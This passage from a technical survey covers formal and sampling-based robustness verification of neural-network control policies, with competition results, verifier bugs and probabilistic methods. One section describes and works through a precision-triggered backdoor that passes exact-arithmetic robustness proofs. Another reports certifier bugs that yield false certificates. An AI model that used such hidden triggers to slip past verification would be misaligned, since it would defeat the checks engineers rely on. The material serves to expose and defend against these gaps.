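The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its instances change only a single pixel. The transformers are much smaller, yet α,β-CROWN failed to decide more than a third of their instances. The success rates for the transformers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet would be higher on ordinary images, because the proposers removed the instances that a simple CROWN-style bound could already prove.

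An engineer can reasonably expect formal verification to give an answer for a policy with a few sensor inputs and a few thousand weights. A policy that reads camera images is more like an image classifier, and Marzari and colleagues consider the conflict between scale and precision especially severe for reinforcement-learning policies with many inputs.

### From "verified" to "robust in use"

Suppose a verifier has proven that a policy is locally robust at some state. To conclude that its output will stay within δ at this state in use, the engineer also has to assume that:

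1. The network that the verifier analysed is the one that runs.
2. The running network computes the outputs that the proof describes.
3. The verifier has no bug that affects the result.
4. The box contains every disturbance that will occur at this state.

Each of these assumptions has failed in practice or in experiments.

### Proofs about part of the system

A deployed policy is often one part of a longer program. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to verify a fault detector for satellites. The detector condenses measurements of a spinning wheel's speed and friction into histograms, then passes these to two small networks with ten hidden neurons each. The verifier Marabou could handle the networks, but no tool could analyse the Python code that builds the histograms. The group therefore verified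 only the networks, and had to work out by other means which histograms noisy measurements could produce.

Simplifying a network to make it easier to verify creates the same gap. A proof about a transformer with batch normalisation doesn't apply to the original with layer normalisation, so anyone who wants to rely on the proof has to deploy the simplified network.

### Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

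Proofs normally treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a deployed network almost always computes in floating point, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Rounding also makes the order of additions matter, and parallel hardware may change that order between runs, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

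Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the network's exact output, and practically sound if it bounds whatever the deployed network may compute. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness. For instance, interval arithmetic covers the floating-point result if the verifier is given an order of operations that produces the most extreme value, but a parallel chip may use an order that the verifier didn't analyze.

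To show how much this can matter, they built networks with hidden behaviour that is triggered only by the precision or order of operations in certain environments. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks as deployed.

Policy A can carry a simple backdoor of this type. Let

r = (x₁ + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴,

and subtract 4 · ReLU(x₁ − r) from z. In exact arithmetic r equals x₁, so the new term is always zero and the robustness proof for policy A still holds. In single precision with ordinary rounding, r is 0 when x₁ = 1. At the corner (1, 1), z then falls from 1.5 to −2.5 and the braking probability is 0.076, as low as policy B's. The output at the reference state doesn't change. More than half of the square now violates the threshold, so a few random draws on the vehicle's own hardware would expose what the proof missed.

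Sampled checks have the advantage that they can run the deployed program itself, but they lose it when they run on a different machine from the one used in deployment.

The danger is much smaller if nobody has tampered with the network. Single-precision rounding changes the ordinary policy A's braking probability by less than a millionth, far less than the 0.0135 between its largest distance and the threshold. Rounding can still change the verdict when a property holds with no margin. In exact arithmetic, policy A's z never exceeds 1.5, but in single precision it can come out about one ten-millionth higher. A sensible precaution is to prove the property for a slightly stricter threshold, with a margin that covers the deployed network's rounding error.

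Some tools account for their own rounding. PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness. This protects the bounds against errors in the verifier's arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the deployed network's order of operations can vary. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help either, because the proof still describes a network that computes without rounding. They see more promise in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic for certificates based on how fast a network's output can change.

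### Wrong answers from verifiers

The organisers of the 2025 competition counted the results twice. Under the strict count, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they reran it in their own environment. Under the tolerant count, they also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶, because they had found that the same input could give different outputs on different hardware. The tolerant count accepts more counterexamples and so exposes more "proven" answers as wrong. These are the results for the regular track:

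| Tool | Score (strict) | Instances decided (strict) | Errors (strict) | Errors (tolerant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The error columns also include claimed violations for which a tool supplied no counterexample, but several tools that their developers describe as sound did report false properties as proven.

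The clearest cases come from SoundnessBench. Each of its 50 instances has a violation, so "proven" is always the wrong answer. Its designers hid the violations where ordinary gradient attacks rarely find them. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the benchmark, found a violation in every instance. NeuralSAT found 30 and declared 12 other instances proven. CORA found none and declared 18 proven. Under the strict count, all of these wrong proofs earned points, even though the same table credits α,β-CROWN with a counterexample for every instance. The tolerant count treated them as errors, which reduced both tools' scores on this benchmark to zero.

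A similar contradiction appears on CIFAR-100. NNV ranked first under the strict count, with 190 of 200 instances proven, but α,β-CROWN got credit for 29 counterexamples under the same count. These add up to 219, so at least 19 instances must have earned points both as proven and as having a counterexample. The tolerant count lists exactly 19 errors for NNV. The errors may come from a method that NNV's developers had added for larger networks, which uses conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

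SobolBox is a sampling tool that does not use the network's weights. It spreads test points evenly over the box and refines the most extreme outputs with an optimiser. Its developer labels its "no violation" answers "high-confidence but unsound". It did well with few inputs, deciding all 32 instances with two inputs and all 60 with four, and making one error on ACAS Xu. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, 413 of its "no violation" answers were accepted and 403 errors were recorded under the tolerant count. This fits the earlier calculations of how quickly the violating share of a box can shrink as inputs are added.

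The 150-point penalty was a weaker deterrent to such guessing than it seems, because a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero. SobolBox ended with −4,850 points on a benchmark of encoded logic puzzles, which counted as zero, the same score it would have received for not entering.

The VNN-COMP organisers changed the rules for 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tolerance on the property can turn a true property into a false one, so that a proof and a counterexample both seem correct. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the box, and the organisers rerun it in one fixed software environment. If its output violates the property exactly, it refutes any "proven" result. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets full points,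 but the organisers don't penalise tools that returned "proven". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also uses floating point, so the verdict on borderline cases still depends on the software. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, and SobolBox came twelfth of thirteen tools.

Bugs can also affect certifiers outside the competition. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the software behind *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. The software certifies an output by comparing the gap between the top scores with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast that gap can change as the input changes.

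One bug made the software compute a bound on sensitivity that was far too low for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left its real sensitivity essentially unchanged. The software then certified the network as correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images. The group found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

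Another bug made the certifier certify any output whose scores were all equal, however large the perturbation. Someone with access to the weights could search for an input that produced such an output. Rounding also produced an incorrect Lipschitz bound of exactly zero for networks with very small weights.

### Checking the verifier

When a verifier answers "proven", others have nothing to check unless it also writes out its proof, whereas they can check a counterexample directly. For policy A, the proof could list the two cases, S ≤ 0.5 and S ≥ 0.5, with the slopes and multipliers that give the bounds in each. A short independent program could confirm that the cases cover the square and that the arithmetic is right, regardless of how the verifier found them. A proof for a large network may have a huge number of cases, but checking it is still simpler than finding it. Kaulen and colleagues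 name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

Tobler and colleagues instead proved their own certifier correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check code against a mathematical specification, and used exact fractions rather than floating point. Each layer has a bound on how much it can stretch a change in its input, and the certifier multiplies these bounds together. It does this once, after which certifying each output takes only a few comparisons.

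This method sacrifices precision. For policy A, it gives a Lipschitz bound of about 2.83 on z, twice the true maximum of 1.41. It can certify that "brake" remains the top action only within a distance of 0.35 from the reference state, although this is true throughout the square. The correctness proof covers only the certifier, so the deployed network's arithmetic can differ from what the certifier assumes. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

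### Boxes that don't match the real disturbances

A box can include states where a different output would be right. Afzal and colleagues inspected the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for one digit classifier at ε = 0.03. In some of them, a 0 had come to look like a 6, so the new label was reasonable. They give the share of such false alarms as 12.86%, but their counts are 79 of 695, or 11.4%. They then changed the query to accept any label that several other classifiers had given the original image, and report that false alarms fell to about 3%. For a policy, the equivalent would be to list every acceptable action at the reference state and search only for states where the policy chooses an action not on the list.

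A box can also include inputs that could never occur. Longuet and colleagues built theirs by perturbing each series of measurements ten times and taking the lowest and highest value of every histogram bar. Some histograms in this box have bars that don't add up to 1, which no measurements could produce. The verifier may return one of these as a counterexample.

The same box can leave out histograms that do occur. If the height of a bar varies continuously, an eleventh random perturbation has a 2/11, or 18%, chance of putting it outside the range of the first ten, and each histogram has several bars. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both faults. They used ten perturbations because adding more changed the box little but sharply increased the running time. Their results are still useful for finding weaknesses, such as a strong sensitivity to rescaling the measurements by more than 2%, but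 a proof over this box doesn't establish robustness to the noise.

Common disturbances can lie far outside a small box. Blur can change a pixel beside a sharp edge from 0 to about 0.5, while ε = 1/255 allows a change of 0.004. If a vehicle is approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second, a rangefinder reading that is a tenth of a second old is 2 metres too long, so a 10-centimetre box around it doesn't contain the true distance. A box large enough to cover such errors would also contain many states that call for a different action.

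Modelling the disturbance directly is better than checking a box of pixels. In one competition benchmark, a second network turns a few numbers into a distorted image and passes it to a digit classifier. The verifier checks a small range of those numbers, and three tools decided all 72 instances. The proof covers the distortions the second network can generate, which may differ from those of a real camera. Another benchmark covers camera movement, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, probably less than the vibration on most robots.

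### What "not robust" leaves out

A counterexample proves that a policy is not locally robust, but it doesn't show how common violations are or how large they get. Policy A is not robust at δ = 0.08. About 30% of the square violates the threshold, but the distance never exceeds 0.087. Policy B is not robust at δ = 0.1, where only 0.07% of the square violates the threshold, but the distance reaches 0.655. Verification gives both policies the same verdict, although an engineer might accept policy A after reconsidering the threshold and would want to repair policy B or get better sensors.

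Some methods compute the whole violating region instead of a single counterexample. For policy B, such a method would return the triangle in the corner of the square. In their comparison of verification methods, Marzari and colleagues list only a few that can do this, all limited to fully connected networks. α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT are not among them.

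## Methods that combine sampling and proof

Random sampling is fast but can't rule out a violation. A proof can, but it may take too long to find. Several methods combine the two. Some guarantee robustness for every state in the neighbourhood, while others guarantee it only for most states or only with a stated confidence.

### Checking every state

If a neighbourhood has few enough states to test them all, doing so proves whether the policy is robust there. Elashkin and Grumberg do this for policies whose states consist of discrete variables, as in the taxi game. Their search runs the policy on every state one step from the reference state, then two steps, and so on. One step changes a number by 1 or replaces a category, such as the passenger's location, with another. The search doesn't continue past a state where the action changes. Because it visits states in order of distance, the first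 states it finds with a different action are the closest, and their distance gives the exact robustness radius. The search only queries the policy, so it also works when the policy runs on a remote service.

The search also returns the states themselves. In the taxi's pickup state, the three states in the trained network's region differ only in the passenger's destination, which should not affect a pickup. Elashkin and Grumberg compare actions, but the same approach works for output distributions if the tester compares each state's distance from the reference with δ.

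Digital sensors make many inputs discrete. Suppose an 8-bit converter gives each input of the example policies 256 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1. The square then has 65,536 states. Running both policies on every state finds 55 violations for policy B and proves policy A robust. If the tester runs the deployed program on the hardware it is deployed on, and the same input always gives the same output, the result also covers rounding errors, which proofs in exact arithmetic don't.

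Enumeration soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Ten such inputs give about 10²⁴ states. For 8-bit images and ε = 1/255, each pixel can take three values, so 20 pixels already give 3.5 billion images.

### Grids and Lipschitz constants

With continuous inputs, testing a finite number of states proves robustness only if there is a limit on how much the output can change between them. A Lipschitz constant L provides this limit. If no input changes by more than h, the distance from the reference output changes by at most L·h.

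Suppose the tester runs the policy on a grid such that every state in the box is within h of a grid point. This h is the grid's covering radius. If M is the largest distance at any grid point, then

largest distance in the box ≤ M + L·h,

because the worst state has a grid point within h of it.

For policy A, changing both inputs by h changes both x₁ + x₂ and z by at most 2h. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the braking probability changes by at most h/2, and L = 0.5. Since M is at most 0.0865, the grid proves robustness at δ = 0.1 if L·h is at most 0.0135. A grid with 38 points per input is fine enough, so 1,444 forward passes prove that policy A is robust on the whole square. Without L, no number of random draws could prove this. The same grid shows that policy B isn't robust, because the grid point nearest the corner is a violation.

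If z depends in the same way on the sum of d inputs, L grows to d/4 and the grid has to be finer along every input:

| Inputs d | Grid points per input | Total grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 1,444 |
| 3 | 56 | 175,616 |
| 5 | 93 | about 7 billion |
| 10 | 186 | about 5 × 10²² |

A loose value of L makes this worse. Multiplying the limits of policy A's separate layers gives L = 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. The grid then needs 5,625 points. With ten inputs, doubling L multiplies the number of points by about a thousand.

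The value of L should also be chosen for the box being checked. Policy B is robust at ε = 0.95, where its steep term is zero throughout the box. The steepest slope anywhere in policy B gives L = 20, and a proof with that value needs about two million grid points. If a verifier first shows that the steep term can't become active in this box, L falls to 0.5 and 1,296 points are enough.

### Why an estimated Lipschitz constant is not enough

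One way to estimate L is to measure the policy's gradient at random states. CLEVER, a robustness score for image classifiers, uses the same approach. It fits a statistical model to gradients sampled near an image, then uses the resulting L to estimate how large a perturbation must be to change the label.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of an ordinary network, so the output is constant except where the rounded value jumps. Random states almost never fall on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant, however sensitive it is. CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory's assumptions and has nearly the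 same effect.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends the CLEVER score by arguing that it is computed from the network's raw scores, which avoids the flat ends of the sigmoid, and that a large sample of perturbed images will probably include some outside a small region of uninformative gradients. It accepts that rounding steps need separate treatment. These points make the estimate more credible, but a proof needs an L that is guaranteed to be large enough.

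Policy B shows the problem without any rounding step. In 29% of runs, all 1,000 random states miss the steep region, and the largest sampled gradient gives an estimate of about 0.39 for L, when the correct value is 20. With this estimate, a grid of 20 points per input gives an upper bound of 0.106 on the distance, but the true maximum is 0.655. With L = 20, the same grid gives a valid bound, but it is above 1 and therefore useless.

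### Testing first and proving the rest

Testing and verification can also run one after the other. A fast search looks for violations first, and the verifier then checks only the states where the search found none. The result is as strong as a proof, provided that only the verifier can label a state robust.

Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues tested this approach at Airbus in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024). Each network predicted the stress at 81 places in an aircraft structure from 216 load measurements, using two hidden layers of 165 neurons. The networks weren't policies, but the property was close to local robustness: if every load changed by at most 5%, no predicted stress could change by more than 5%, or by more than 1 unit where the stress was small. Airbus had previously checked this by random sampling, which was slow and covered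 only part of each neighbourhood.

The group checked 1,000 inputs in three stages. A gradient attack looked for violations, CROWN's linear bounds tried to prove the inputs that survived, and an exact mixed-integer solver handled the remainder. The table gives the results for two networks, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for 500:

| Stage | 2 epochs | Time | 500 epochs | Time |
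|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 442 violations | 10.7 s | 448 violations | 11.5 s |
| CROWN | 554 proven | 2.0 s | 529 proven | 1.9 s |
| Exact solver | 4 proven | 3.9 s | 23 proven | 307 s |
| All three stages | 1,000 decided | 16.6 s | 1,000 decided | 320 s |
| Exact solver alone | 1,000 decided | 267 s | 1,000 decided | 1,091 s |

The attack found a violation at every input that had one, but the group only knew this because the later stages proved the other inputs robust. Without the attack, the total time rose to 267 seconds for the first network and 827 seconds for the second, because the exact solver then had to find the violations.

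The time saved depends on how many inputs the faster stages can decide. In the second network, 23 inputs took 96% of the running time. Ducoffe and colleagues expect verification to take longer as they make their networks more robust, because the attack will then decide fewer inputs. The first stage could miss Policy B's violations, since most gradient searches stop before reaching them, but the later stages would still find them.

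### Linear bounds and known noise

A linear relaxation fails as a proof if its bound allows a forbidden value anywhere in the box, even in a tiny part of it. If the noise distribution is known, the same linear bound can give an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, did this for classifiers. Suppose g(x) is positive whenever the top label stays the same, and a verifier has shown that g(x) ≥ c·x + b throughout the box. The label then stays the same with at least the probability that c·x + b is positive. This is easy to bound because c·x + b is just a weighted sum of the noisy inputs. The method covers Gaussian noise and independent bounded noise. (Gaussian noise can leave the box, where the linear bound may fail, so the calculation has to allow for that probability too.)

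Weng and colleagues certified perturbations up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case method could on small networks, and up to 32.8% larger on large ones, by accepting a 0.01% chance of a changed label. The remaining 99.99% is a probability over the noise. They call it a confidence level, but it is not a statistical one because the method involves no sampling.

As with sampled checks, the result is only as reliable as the noise model. The version for bounded noise assumes independent errors, so it doesn't apply to sensors whose errors share a cause.

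When the linear bound is too loose, sampling can improve the estimate. Mangal and colleagues proposed working backwards from the forbidden outputs to a set of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that contains every violation. Their algorithm then uses a form of importance sampling, which samples only inside these regions and weights the results by how likely the noise is to fall there.

For policy B, an analysis that splits on the steep ReLU proves that violations can occur only where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.9. This triangle fills 0.125% of the square, so the violation probability under uniform noise is guaranteed to be at most 0.00125. About 58% of the triangle violates the threshold. If 1,000 draws inside it give roughly that fraction, the estimated violation probability is 0.00072, with a 95% margin of about 0.00004. On average, 1,000 draws from the whole square would contain less than one violation.

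The advantage is much larger in the ten-input version of policy B. Plain sampling would need about 10²¹ draws to find one violation, but 1,000 draws from the corresponding corner region contain about 63 violations. The method needs the probability of each region, which is easy to calculate for this corner but hard for general polyhedra with many inputs. Mangal and colleagues defined their property over pairs of nearby inputs and published the algorithm without experiments.

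### Sampling inside the verifier

A linear relaxation needs a range of possible values for each hidden neuron, and in deep networks the computed ranges are often much too wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, a method that uses sampled ranges instead. It runs the network on random states from the box, records the lowest and highest value that enters each ReLU, and builds the relaxation from these ranges.

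In the paper's example, a small network has outputs between −33.0 and 18.9. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −56 and 32, and CROWN gives −42 and 24.3. When CROWN uses ranges sampled from 10,000 states, its bounds tighten to −34.4 and 24.2.

A sampled range can be too narrow, which may make the output bounds wrong for some states. The basic guarantee is therefore that, with a chosen confidence, the bounds hold for at least a chosen share of the box. The sample size comes from the same formula as for a clean run, with the permitted error divided among the neurons. For one neuron, 4,603 draws should cover 99.9% of the box with 99% confidence. But the formula is correct only for one end of a range, and the paper applies it to both ends together. The actual confidence is then about 94%, and reaching 99% takes about 6,600 draws.

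A guarantee for most of the box can be weak, as policy B shows. If a sample of 1,000 states misses the region where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.9, PT-LiRPA treats the steep ReLU as permanently inactive and in effect analyses policy A. After a further split, it would declare policy B robust, which is correct for 99.9% of the square but wrong at the corner. Interval arithmetic would prevent this mistake because it gives the exact range of x₁ + x₂, but it usually overestimates ranges in deeper layers.

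The paper also offers a stronger guarantee, which covers every state in the box with stated confidence. It widens each sampled range by a margin based on the gaps between the most extreme values in the sample. Extreme-value theory justifies this margin if the values thin out regularly as they approach the true limit. If they don't, the margin can be far too small. When a sample misses policy B's corner, about half of the sampled values of z are exactly 1, the lowest value seen. The gap between the two lowest values is then zero, and so is the margin, although the true minimum is −2.5. For ReLU networks, the paper proposes splitting every ReLU and sampling each case separately, but the number of cases can then grow exponentially.

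At 99% confidence or more, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's and up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods. These ratios compare different guarantees, so they don't show that PT-LiRPA is better by those factors. PT-LiRPA's basic guarantee still refers to a share of uniform draws, although the paper presents the method's independence from any particular noise distribution as an advantage over PROVEN. States rare under uniform noise may be common in deployment.

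### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the policy with one that is easier to certify. The smoothed policy averages the original policy's output over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every input. For a policy that samples its actions, the controller can implement this averaging by adding fresh noise once per decision and running the original policy. For a deterministic policy, the controller takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the state.

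Suppose the original policy chooses between braking and continuing, and brakes with probability p > 1/2 when given a noisy copy of state s. A sensor error of Euclidean length r shifts the centre of the noise by r. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this shift lowers the braking probability most if the original policy brakes on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the error and continues on the other.

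For the probability to be p, that boundary must lie at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from s, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. The error brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by r. So, for any original policy, the braking probability after the error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

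The version of policy B that always chooses the more probable action brakes wherever x₁ + x₂ is below 1.9375. Smoothing it with σ = 0.5 gives a p of about 0.997 at the reference state, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.74 and the certified radius is 1.37. The corner (1, 1) is just outside this radius, at a distance of 1.41. Excluding it is correct because the smoothed policy, like the unsmoothed one, continues there.

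Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. If 997 of 1,000 noisy copies lead to "brake", the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on p is 0.992 at 95% confidence, and the certified radius falls to 1.21. The certificate covers every state within that distance, but the sampling has up to a 5% chance of producing a false certificate. Sampling more copies increases the radius only slowly. Even if every copy leads to "brake", the certified radius is at most about 2.7σ with 1,000 copies and about 4.5σ with a million.

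The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, so it does not cover a vehicle that runs the original policy B without the added noise.

A threshold on the whole output distribution is even easier to certify and requires no sampling. As with Gaussian policies, two Gaussians with the same spread σ have a total variation distance of at most 0.1 if their centres are within 0.251σ of each other. Applying the same policy to states drawn from each Gaussian produces action distributions that are no further apart. Any smoothed policy therefore meets δ = 0.1 for every error up to 0.251σ, whatever its weights or number of actions.

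The disadvantage is that this requires a lot of noise. The corners of a box with d inputs are ε√d from its centre, so σ must be about 4ε√d to cover the box. For the example policies, this means a standard deviation of 5.6, even though sensor errors never exceed 1. For an image of 84 × 84 pixels with ε = 1/255, σ must be about 1.3 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and a policy could hardly act sensibly on images with that much noise.

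The same reasoning can certify rewards over a whole episode. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method by Kumar, Levine and Feizi that bounds the probability that the total reward exceeds a threshold. The attacker has a fixed budget r for the combined length of the perturbations in an episode. If a smoothed policy reaches its target in 95% of undisturbed episodes and r is σ/2, the formula above guarantees at least 87% under attack. But if the attacker spreads that budget evenly over 1,000 steps, each perturbation has a length of only 0.016σ.

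Mu and colleagues bound the expected reward directly, without using thresholds. They treat the attack as a limited change in the distribution of noisy observations and use convex optimisation to find the lowest expected reward such a change could cause. They estimate the quantities involved from sampled episodes and use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. Their bounds were tighter than the earlier method's, and their approach also covers attacks that change a limited number of actions.

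### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a sample of outputs to build a set that will probably contain the next one. For local robustness, the tester draws n states and sorts the distances of their outputs from the reference output, from smallest to largest. The prediction set consists of all output distributions whose distance from the reference is at most the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This set contains the output for a new state with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds for any network, as long as the new state comes from the same distribution as the sample.

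After 1,000 draws, the largest sampled distance M gives a set that contains a new state's output with probability at least 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. This figure is not directly comparable to the 99.7% bound for a clean run, because it is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, whereas the 99.7% bound holds for at least 95% of those samples individually.

When a sample from policy B misses the violating corner, the conformal set contains only braking probabilities between 0.645 and 0.818. The braking probability at almost every new state falls in this range, but at the corner it is 0.076. A conformal set is a reasonable description of normal behaviour, but a tool that reports it as "proven" will sometimes be wrong, as NNV probably was in the 2025 competition.

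### Mapping the violating region

An engineer with a map of the whole violating region can use it to collect training data where the policy fails, estimate how often violations will occur, or switch to a backup controller in those states.

Exact methods split the neighbourhood until every piece is either violating or safe. They take even more computation than ordinary verification and often return the violating region as a huge number of fragments. Approximate methods usually describe the region with fewer, simpler shapes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes RF-ProVe, a method based on random forests, which combine many decision trees trained on random subsets of the data. RF-ProVe learns where the violations are from sampled states, then draws more samples to refine the result. With high confidence, it guarantees a minimum coverage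 of the violating region and a limit on how many safe states it includes by mistake.

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare RF-ProVe with two other approximate methods. On VCAS, a collision-avoidance task for aircraft, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds. RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds to cover 90.5% of the violating region, with an error of 0.06%. The table gives coverage and running time on all four tasks:

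| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

PREMAP, which relies on linear bounds, had no error on any task. The two probabilistic methods had errors of at most 0.5%. Both were faster than PREMAP on every task, but neither was always the fastest.

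Coverage is incomplete partly because Policy B's violating region is a triangle, and a map made of boxes can only approximate its diagonal side. The best single box covers half of the triangle, three cover 75%, and it takes 11 to get past 90% if each new box fills half of a remaining gap. A method that relies on sampling also needs a sample to land in the region before it can map it.

For a backup controller, whether the map misses violations or includes safe states matters more than the size of the error. If the map contains only violations but misses 10% of them, the original policy stays in control in the missed states. An over-approximation includes some safe states, so the backup takes over more often than necessary, but the map covers every violation in the neighbourhood. The survey lists methods that compute over-approximations with proof, though they still scale poorly to large policies.

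## What robustness at one state says about a whole run

A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and each one affects which states it meets next. A local check covers only one of those decisions. To conclude from a set of passed checks that the policy is safe in operation, an engineer also has to assume that:

1. The policy's output at each tested state is a good one.
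2. The same output would be good for every other state in the neighbourhood.
3. The tested states represent those that the policy will meet.
4. Differences of up to δ do no harm when they occur at every decision.

### A robust policy can be wrong

A policy that ignores its input is locally robust at every state, for any ε and δ. For example, a vehicle that always continues would pass every robustness check even though it would hit the first obstacle in its path.

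Zhang and colleagues built a game with three states and two actions in which an adversary can make any state look like any other. The best policy earns a point at every step without the adversary, but nothing when the adversary is present. A policy that chooses either action with equal probability in every state earns a point half the time, and the adversary can't change that. A policy that always takes the first action is just as robust, but it earns a point at every step from two of the starting states and nothing from the third.

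A robustness check therefore needs separate evidence that the reference output is correct. For a single decision, the engineer can list the actions that would be dangerous anywhere in the neighbourhood and use a verifier to rule them out, as in the queries about driving into an obstacle.

### Where a good policy has to change its action

A robot driving towards a pillar should steer left if the pillar is slightly to the right of its path, and right if the pillar is slightly to the left. If the policy always takes its top action, it fails the check at every state within ε of the point where it switches between left and right, because some neighbouring state gets the opposite action. These failures are not defects, since the correct action does change there.

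Passing the check everywhere could make the robot worse at avoiding the pillar. With ε = 10 centimetres and δ = 0.1, the probability of steering left can change by at most 0.1 when the pillar's position changes by 10 centimetres. The pillar's position must therefore change by more than 90 centimetres for that probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.01. In the middle of that range, the policy picks left and right about equally often, so the robot may wobble between them and hit the pillar. A policy that outputs a steering angle has a similar problem, because a continuous change from left to right includes steering straight ahead.

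Certifying a classifier can end with a warning that the label is sensitive. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a controller still has to act, and such a warning doesn't indicate which action is best. Some wrong actions are also much worse than others, whereas classification usually treats all wrong labels as equally bad.

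### Choosing the states to test

Unlike a classifier's answer, a policy's action affects the next input. A sensor error that changes one action can therefore lead to states that never occur in undisturbed runs. Testing only states logged from undisturbed runs will miss them.

With few inputs, the engineer can cover the whole state space. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the engineer can place reference states 2ε apart along each input and verify each one with radius 2ε and threshold δ/2. Any state s is then within ε of some reference state, and the box around that reference state contains all of B(s, ε). The outputs at s and its neighbours are all within δ/2 of the reference output, so they are within δ of each other and the policy is robust at s. For ε = 0.05, this takes 160,000 proofs with four inputs and about 10 trillion with ten.

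With more inputs, the engineer has to sample the states as well. One way is to run the policy 299 times, pick one random decision from each run, and verify the policy at that state. If the policy is robust at all 299 states and the runs are equally long, then with 95% confidence, at most 1% of decisions occur at non-robust states. This bound comes from the earlier formula for samples with no failures. The samples have to come from separate runs because states from the same run are not independent.

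A run of 1,000 decisions could still include ten at non-robust states. The result also applies only to the conditions of the sampled runs, so those runs should include sensor errors, preferably both random errors and deliberate attacks.

### How small differences add up

If a policy always takes its top action from a finite list and is robust at every state of the undisturbed run, sensor errors never change its action. In the same environment, the disturbed run is then identical to the undisturbed one. Such a policy therefore can't become unsafe through compounding errors, which Marzari and colleagues warn can happen even when a policy is robust at every step.

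A policy that samples its actions has no such protection. While a disturbed and an undisturbed run are in the same state, one can pair their decisions so that they agree with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability that the runs still match after T decisions is therefore at least (1 − δ)ᵀ. This bound soon becomes weak. For δ = 0.1, it is 35% after 10 decisions and 0.5% after 50. Guaranteeing 95% after 1,000 decisions would require a δ of about 0.00005.

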